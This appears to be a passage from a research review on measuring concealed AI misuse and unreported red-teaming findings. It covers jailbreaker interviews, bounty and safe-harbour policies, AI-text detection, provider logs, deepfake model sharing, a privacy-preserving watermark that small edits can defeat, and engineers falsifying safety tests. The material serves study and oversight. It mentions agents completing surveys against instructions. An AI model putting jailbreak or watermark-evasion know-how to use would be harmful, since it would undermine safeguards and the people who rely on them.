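Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks (inputs that make a model produce something its safeguards should block), then asked each one to suggest others. The participants included research scientists, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most wrote jailbreaks out of curiosity or for fun, and some were also worried about the harm AI models could do.

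The study defines this kind of red-teaming as non-malicious, which may be true of people who discuss their findings openly, but this doesn't show that malicious testers are rare. Anyone selling techniques to criminals had good reason to avoid the forums and the interviewers. Refusals also affected the sample. The researchers approached 12 testers who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview.

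Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, came closer to having a sampling frame. They searched two public websites for red-teaming datasets and papers, and listed 107 people who had worked on them. They ranked these people by measures such as downloads and citations, invited 76, starting at the top, and interviewed 22, of whom 15 were doctoral students.

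Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed, compared with 19 of the other 60. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. The list is a bigger limitation, because it contains only people whose work is public and so leaves out any tester who kept every finding secret.

The best evidence about tests cut short comes from China. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) recruited 17 people through social networks and referrals, including in-house testers, university researchers and two outsourced testers. One of the outsourced testers recalled that, on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team defending the system should win, to avoid trouble later. The other had found a serious weakness in weather-prediction software, and managers ordered his team to stop the attacks.

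Both outsourced testers in the study described pressure to hold back, but two people are too few to show how common it is. Even if they had been a random sample of all outsourced testers, the 95% confidence interval for the share who face such pressure would run from about 16% to 100%. The study suggests why this pressure might arise elsewhere. Eleven participants said that testing began only after developers had built the software, when fixing a serious flaw is expensive and can delay the release.

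Studies like these can reveal a range of practices and motives but miss others. Inie et al. and Alvarado Garcia et al. stopped recruiting when further interviews added little new. If 5% of testers sold techniques, a random sample of 28 testers would have a 24% chance of including no sellers. A real sample would be more likely to miss them, since sellers might refuse an interview or lie in it.

### Why findings go unreported

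Some testers have nowhere to report the flaws they find. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and that only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws in their policies. Among companies that provide the underlying models, only 8% had no channel.

A company with a reporting channel may still reject a tester's finding. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of those. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. A survey should therefore ask whether the developer would have accepted the report. Otherwise, it would count testers who followed the rules as having hidden something.

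Reward rules can also discourage reports. OpenAI's public bounty for safety flaws, launched in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks, though the company sometimes runs private campaigns for them (OpenAI, 2026). An attack in which someone else's text takes control of a user's AI agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time. A tester might therefore not report an attack that works one time in ten, even though it could harm many people.

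Testers may also fear losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, for example, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. According to the paper, some researchers respond by sharing their findings with only a few close contacts or by choosing less sensitive subjects.

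This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers who wrote the paper and their colleagues. They were arguing for better protection and may have remembered bad experiences more readily than good ones. But they acknowledge that their sample also left out people who were too worried to do the research at all, which would make fear look less common than it is.

Lawsuits are another worry, because US anti-hacking law lets companies sue people who access a computer without permission. CyberScoop reports that the Justice Department stopped seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research four years ago, but companies can still sue. A US copyright law also restricts bypassing the technical locks on protected works. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Copyright Office believes this law does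 not apply to some common ways of testing AI. But the office did not grant an exemption, so other techniques may still be risky.

Other testers are bound by contract. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many kinds of questions. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a flaw without Anthropic's permission, even after the company fixes it. OpenAI requires a similar agreement for its bounty on biological risks. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues note in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that many red-teamers are not full-time employees of the companies they support. Contractors may therefore worry that complaining about a client will keep them from getting the next job.

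When a bounty hunter reports a flaw to the developer under a nondisclosure agreement, the public and other developers may never hear of it. Surveys should count these cases separately from findings that the tester reported to nobody.

### Safe harbours and flaw disclosure

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises to people who test their released systems in good faith. One is a legal safe harbour, under which the developer would not sue testers who follow its disclosure rules. Such rules typically require testers to respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer could not be the only judge of a tester's good faith.

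The other promise is a technical safe harbour, which would protect testers' accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or developers could offer a transparent appeals process and restore accounts they had suspended unfairly. Neither promise would protect testers from criminal prosecution, because only governments can rule that out.

Piao and colleagues describe proposals for coordinated flaw disclosure, including standard report forms, legal protection and a system for passing reports along the supply chain. Such a system would help because a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. At present, testers may have to distribute reports themselves. The disclosure policy that Anthropic (2026) used until May 2026 asked anyone who found a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each one separately.

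Developers have adopted parts of the safe-harbour proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Later that year, Piao and colleagues found some kind of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, but such a clause may cover only conventional security research.

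HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, introduced standard terms for AI research in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, and lifts any conflicting restrictions in its terms of service. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a business whose chatbot runs on another developer's model could not make it on that developer's behalf.

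Adoption is optional, and it is unclear which major developers, if any, had adopted HackerOne's terms by December 2026. The policy that Anthropic retired in May included HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research, but its record showed no AI safe harbour. The policy excluded adversarial testing of models, although it invited people to report jailbreaks by email. Anthropic alone decided who had acted in good faith. Anthropic's safety bounty works much like a technical safe harbour, but only for participants the company accepts, who get free access to a model they are allowed to attack. OpenAI announced its safety bounty without mentioning legal protection.

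### A feasible survey of testers

A survey could use respondent-driven sampling, in which participants invite people they know, starting with three people (the "seeds") from each of the five groups. Researchers could find academic seeds through published datasets and hobbyist seeds by choosing forum accounts at random. Bounty platforms could forward invitations to their members without revealing names. For the other two groups, former employees and contractors may be easier to approach than current ones.

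The invitations would need careful wording because participants in Anthropic's bounty may say that they take part, but may not identify anyone else who does. An invitation addressed to "anyone who tests AI systems" would not reveal how the recruiter knew the recipient.

Bounty platforms can also help estimate how many testers there are. Suppose a platform reports that 2,000 people submitted an AI flaw through it last year, and 25% of survey respondents say they were among them. The capture–recapture estimate is then 2,000/0.25, or about 8,000 testers. If the platform's users were twice as likely as other testers to answer the survey, the correct figure would be 14,000.

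Researchers would need to ask the platform how many people took part, because published totals often count something else. For example, Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's security bounty had given rewards for 409 flaws since April 2023. One person may have found several of those flaws, and the total leaves out people whose reports OpenAI rejected.

The main question could be about the last finding the respondent did not disclose: "Think of the most recent flaw you found, at least three months ago, that you have not reported to the developer." The three-month cutoff would exclude findings that testers are still preparing to report. Follow-up questions would cover why the respondent had not reported the flaw, who else knew about it and whether anyone had paid for it. In-house staff and contractors would instead describe the last result that someone left out of a report, or the last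 test that someone stopped early.

The survey should not ask how a flaw works, because respondents would be less willing to answer and a file of unfixed flaws would be dangerous if it leaked.

Asking only about the last finding gives every tester equal weight, however many findings they withheld. If nine testers each withheld one flaw because they had nowhere to report it, and a tenth withheld 21 to sell them, selling would be the reason for 10% of the testers but 70% of the flaws. Researchers should therefore also ask how many findings each person withheld in the past year, although a person's last finding may not be typical of the others.

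Researchers should keep results for the five groups separate unless they have good estimates of each group's size. If 40% of hobbyists and 10% of in-house testers had withheld something, the combined figure would be 25% if the two groups were equally large, but 37% if nine in ten testers were hobbyists.

Even a well-run survey would miss many people with something to hide, including hobbyists who work alone and testers with strict confidentiality agreements. Criminals would have little reason to take part, and some crowdworkers may not realise that their task was red-teaming.

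The survey would also miss flaws that nobody found because testers were too afraid to look. Someone who dropped a project for fear of a lawsuit could truthfully report no undisclosed findings. Harsher rules could therefore lower the survey's count of concealed flaws while leaving more flaws in the products. Asking whether respondents had abandoned a planned test in the past year would identify some of these cases, but would miss people who were deterred from testing at all.

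## Checking self-reports against logs and other traces

Some concealed conduct leaves a trace, such as a chat history, a download record or a phrase that chatbots overuse. Researchers can compare survey answers with these traces to measure the survey's error instead of assuming it, as the Geneva study did with the voting register.

The most informative check compares each person's answer with that person's record. Suppose 1,000 students say whether a chatbot helped with an essay, and all share their chat histories. The histories show that 400 had help, and 280 of those said so. Of the other 600, 12 wrongly said "yes". The survey therefore identified 70% of users and had a false-yes rate of 2%. Researchers need these two rates to correct the results of similar surveys.

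If researchers have only totals, they can tell that the survey's 29.2% is 10.8 points lower than the 40% found in the histories, but not how many people gave false answers in each direction. Traces can also be wrong. For example, a student who used a friend's account would have a clean history.

### AI-written text in scientific papers

A scientific paper can contain both a self-report of AI use and a trace of it. The self-report is the authors' disclosure, which He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals required. The trace is the paper's wording, which can show whether the authors used AI.

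The newest estimate comes from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, who examined 1.19 million open-access papers. They started from 379 words that had become more common since ChatGPT's release, from "delves" to ordinary words such as "these". For each word, they extended the 2018–2022 trend to predict how many papers would contain it if nobody used AI. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a predicted 33%. The lowest share of AI-assisted abstracts that could explain this is:

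lowest share = (observed share − predicted share) / (1 − predicted share) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 25%

The true share is higher if some AI-assisted abstracts don't contain the word. The researchers therefore counted papers that contained at least one word from a longer list, since nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one of them. They estimated that 77% of papers published in 2025 were AI-assisted, and 89% of those published in December. In simulations where they knew the true share, their estimates were always within two percentage points of it.

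Those simulations could not test the prediction itself. The estimate will be too high if scientists pick up chatbots' vocabulary from reading it, and too low if they delete telltale words. The 89% is also a share of papers, not researchers. If every paper had five authors, each with an independent 30% chance of using AI on it, 83% of papers would contain some AI-assisted text.

Far fewer authors disclose AI use than appear to use it. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to the BMJ Group's journals between April and November 2024, when disclosure was mandatory. Only 5.7% disclosed AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 52% of papers published in 2024 used AI. If the rate was similar among the BMJ Group manuscripts, about one in nine authors who used AI disclosed it.

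He and Bu found an even lower rate, with only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 (0.1%) disclosing AI help with writing. For early 2025, they estimated that the rate of AI use was about 40 times the disclosure rate. However, they searched only the methods and acknowledgements sections, and a few journals collect disclosures in cover letters or submission forms that readers never see.

Surveys that don't tie answers to a particular paper give figures closer to the text estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of researchers said they used AI for writing. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors do not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use. Researchers seem more willing to admit AI use in a survey than in a paper that carries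 their name.

Many researchers may also think there is nothing to disclose. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) surveyed 109 computer scientists, who on average thought disclosure was usually necessary for using AI to generate synthetic data but rarely for using it to make a paper more readable. Yet disclosure statements appeared in 40% of papers accepted at one major computer science conference in 2025 and in 64% of submissions to another for 2026. Some of these statements say that the authors did not use AI, so these figures are not the shares of authors who used it, but they do show that low disclosure is not inevitable.

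Authors may disclose their use of LLMs selectively. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a small sample of disclosures in which about 80% mentioned proofreading and editing and only 3.5% mentioned generating text. Word counts can't establish whether the other disclosures concealed text generation, because edited and generated text can contain the same words typical of LLM output.

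*AI and the research assistant* (2026) found 1,167 disclosures of AI use in 16,300 economics working papers, but notes that authors who disclosed nothing may still have used it.

### Checking the detectors

Researchers can test an AI-text detector on writing from before ChatGPT's release, which is very unlikely to be a chatbot's work. This is an advantage over survey questions. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to ten cancer journals. It wrongly flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts from before the release, or 0.22%. In 2024, it flagged 2,749 of 11,959, or 23%. At the earlier error rate, about 26 of those would be mistakes.

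The same publisher required authors to disclose AI use. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report in *Nature* that fewer than 25% of authors did so. This figure could refer to all authors, in which case disclosure was about as common as detection, or only to authors whose text the detector flagged, in which case more than three quarters of them broke the rule.

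Missed cases are harder to measure than false alarms. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) examined 7,251 medical articles, of which the detector flagged 195. Fifteen articles disclosed AI use, and the detector flagged only six of those. The two-list formula from capture–recapture gives 195 × 15 / 6, or about 490 AI-assisted articles, 2.5 times the number flagged. Because the overlap is only six articles, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 200 to 800. The estimate would also be wrong if authors who disclose AI use tend to use it more lightly or more heavily than those who don't.

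### Survey respondents who let AI answer

Respondents can also use AI to answer a survey, including one about AI misuse. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 Americans to answer questions about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. The web page recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. The researchers suspected AI use if someone copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted text at least once for every open-ended question. They also counted anyone who admitted using AI.

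| Platform and version of the survey | Participants | Suspected of using AI | Admitted using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% | 0% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% | 0% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% | 38.8% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes, pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% | 31.4% |

Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, although they were told that their answer would not affect their pay. In the ordinary Mechanical Turk survey, 39 people showed the suspicious copying and pasting, and 17 of them (44%) admitted using AI. Some of those admissions may have been careless clicks.

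None of the interventions clearly worked. Suspected cases fell from four to none when participants were asked not to use AI, but that could easily be chance. Disabling copy and paste reduced suspected use on Mechanical Turk, though the researchers had to estimate it differently there. With pasting disabled, however, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question, and 13.7% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had switched off the code that blocked pasting. Xu and Malkin still recommend recording copy-and-paste events and asking people not to use AI, because the request makes expectations clear and might have some effect.

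The researchers had no definitive record of who used AI. Their checks could miss someone who photographed the questions and used the AI's reply for only one or two answers, and could wrongly flag someone who drafted answers in a word processor.

Respondents who answer with AI could distort a survey of misuse in the same way as other careless respondents. Suspected AI users were significantly more likely to say they had operated a drone, and only 67.4% passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of other respondents. They may have used AI to write the long answers and clicked through the rest at random, which would produce false admissions. Recording keystrokes would help identify them, but laboratory staff who fear exposure may refuse to take a survey that logs their typing.

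Software agents that fill in web forms without human help are a newer problem. Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused to complete the survey in all 90 attempts. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times, but Perplexity's agent finished seven of its 30 attempts. Across all versions of the survey, the agents completed 63 surveys and reported AI use in 61, so asking directly about AI use detected the agent in nearly every completed survey. A user could instruct an agent to answer "no", but the experiment did not test this.

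### Provider logs and banned accounts

AI companies have the fullest record of what people do with their products, because they can log every prompt and reply. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, analyses such logs without staff having to read private chats. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group without personal details. Analysts see only groups large enough to hide any individual. OpenAI also used a model to sort messages in a 2025 study of ChatGPT use, so that researchers did not have to read them.

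These analyses count conversations rather than people. If 0.1% of 10 million conversations concern fraud, those 10,000 conversations could come from 10,000 users or from 50 who had 200 each. Intent is also hard to judge from a chat. A request for a fake bank email might come from a fraudster or from someone training staff to recognise such emails.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports about accounts they have banned for activities such as hacking and fraud. These reports describe selected cases, often in detail, and can establish that a kind of misuse happens. The number of bans is a poor guide to how common it is, because:

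bans = offending accounts × share detected + innocent accounts × share banned by mistake

Suppose fraudsters use 20,000 accounts and the provider detects and bans 10% of them, or 2,000. A year later, they use only 10,000 accounts, but a better detector finds 40%. Bans double to 4,000 although the number of fraudulent accounts has halved. If the provider also has 50 million innocent accounts and wrongly bans one in 50,000 each year, that adds 1,000 bans. Such mistakes do happen, and good-faith researchers have been suspended. One fraudster can also hold many accounts and open new ones after a ban.

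Reports to outside bodies have the same limits. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 30,000 reports that a US child-protection centre received in 2025 about users trying to generate sexual images of children. Several reports may concern one person, and undetected attempts produce no report.

Providers could estimate how much misuse their detectors miss by reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations, much as hospital reviewers searched patient records for unreported harm. If reviewers found misuse in four of 20,000 such conversations, the detectors would be missing about 2,000 cases in every 10 million, with a 95% interval of roughly 500 to 5,000 because the estimate rests on only four cases. A provider could also survey users who consent to having their answers compared with their logs, although the logs would not cover other companies' chatbots.

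### Deepfake models and the forums that share them

Outsiders don't need a company's permission to count what people post on public websites. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites where people share AI models, for models adapted to produce images of a real person. They found almost 35,000, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Most were on Civitai, where the researchers collected every model tagged "Celebrity" and searched the descriptions for sexual terms. Of the 2,000 deepfake models they analyzed more closely, 96% depicted women.

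The count depends on labels that the models' creators chose. It misses untagged models and those shared privately, and some of the models it includes may produce only harmless pictures. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so they judged each model's purpose from its name and description.

Fifteen million downloads could come from 5 million people who took three models each or from 300,000 who took 50 each. Automated programs that copy whole collections would reduce the number of people further. Some people never use the models they download, and others make thousands of images with one. The download count therefore can't confirm or refute the share of teenagers or adults who admit making sexual deepfakes.

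Forum posts show more about how people learn to make such images. Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 comments from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, covering 165 days in 2025. On 4chan, users shared 156 files for adapting image models to 141 female celebrities, along with guides and advice for beginners. Reddit had more advertising, including links to 54 commercial "nudification" apps.

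People are even harder to count on 4chan than on the model-sharing sites. Only 391 users posted under a name, and they wrote 12,069 of the comments, about 31 each. There were about 8,700 anonymous users if they were equally active, but about 90,000 if they averaged three comments each. Reddit's 17,386 account names are not a count of people either.

Enforcement can remove traces of misuse without stopping it. Medeiros and colleagues found that users pass models and guides through temporary file-sharing services and private messaging apps. They also report that Civitai's policy on real people's likenesses had a measurable effect. If public downloads fall after such a policy, it could mean that fewer people are making deepfakes, that people are getting the models elsewhere, or both.

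### A watermark that estimates totals

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's output so that anyone with the secret key can later recognise the text. Ordinary watermarks are designed to identify individual texts, which gives users a reason to remove them. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) recounts that critics accused Anthropic of surveillance when it introduced a watermark in 2026.

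Han and Hashimoto proposed an alternative in November 2026 that applies the logic of randomized response to the text itself. It estimates what share of a collection came from the model while revealing little about any one text:

1. The provider chooses a secret key. A hash function uses it to assign every possible text a colour, green or red, with an equal chance of each.
2. When a user sends a request, the model writes a reply but does not show it yet.
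3. If the reply is green, the user receives it.
4. If it is red, the user receives it with a probability of 37%. Otherwise the model discards it and writes another, up to a fixed limit.
5. Later, an analyst with the key checks the colour of every text in a collection, such as a year group's essays, and counts the green ones.

About half of human-written texts will be green by chance. For the model's texts, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37), or 73%. The estimate then has the same form as for a die or a spinner:

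share written by the model = (share of green texts − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50)

If 1,138 of 2,000 essays (56.9%) are green, the estimated share written by the model is 0.069/0.23, or 30%. There would then be about a 39% chance that the model wrote a given green essay and about a 19% chance that it wrote a given red one, so neither colour would be enough evidence to accuse a student.

The 37% sets the level of privacy. In the paper's notation it is *e*^(−ε), with ε = 1. Raising ε to 2 reduces it to 14%, which makes 88% of the model's texts green. This makes the estimates more precise, but each colour then reveals more.

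In tests with 2,000 passages of web text, 90% of the estimates fell within about 7 percentage points of the centre of their range when ε was 1, and within 4 points when it was 2. In a harder test with 100 essays on the same topic and ε at 2, the typical error was about 11 points. When ε was 1, the model had to write only about 1.5 replies for each one it delivered.

Unlike a survey, this method asks students nothing, so the result does not depend on their candour. It is unaffected by students who would hide their use of the model, or by those who did not use it but would refuse to say "yes" when a survey's instructions required it. A university could compare the result with the share of students who admit using the model, and so measure under-reporting across the whole group without identifying anyone.

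The method's main weakness is that small edits can defeat it. Changing one word in the part of the text that the hash function uses gives the text a new colour at random, so an edited text looks like a human one. If the model wrote 30% of essays and students edited half of those in this way, the estimated share would be about 15%. The method also works less well for computer code, because the model often has few ways to answer and discarding a reply may only produce the same one again.

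The privacy protection weakens when one person submits many texts, just as it weakens when a survey asks someone the same randomized question repeatedly. Han and Hashimoto do not guarantee privacy for unlimited use. Their experiments used small, openly available models. A real system would count only text from providers that adopted it.

### What leaves no usable trace

People who run a model on their own computer leave no provider log. Hawkins and colleagues report that someone can adapt an image model to a particular person with as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer machine. The only record may be one download of the original model among millions from a public site, and there may be no record at all if the model came from a friend.

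Skilled offenders can avoid leaving the traces that expose careless ones, for example by rewriting AI text, spreading their requests over several accounts or using a different provider for each step. Comparing survey answers with traces therefore tests the survey only on people who left them. If 60% of the people a provider caught admit their misuse in a survey, the rate may be much lower among those who hid it well enough to escape detection.

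Safety shortcuts inside AI companies may leave better traces than most misuse by users. A company's computers can log when a test started, how long it ran and what it produced. An engineer who marks a test as passed without running it leaves a result with no matching run in the logs. But the company can delete these logs or refuse to share them. An engineer who can falsify a result may also be able to alter the log.

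An outside auditor with access to the logs could randomly select 200 tests reported as passed and look for a record of each run. If ten had no record, the estimated share of passed tests without one would be 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 9%. The auditor would have to ask about those ten, since a computer fault can also erase a record. Even when a record exists, an engineer could have run an easier version of the test or repeated it until the model passed.
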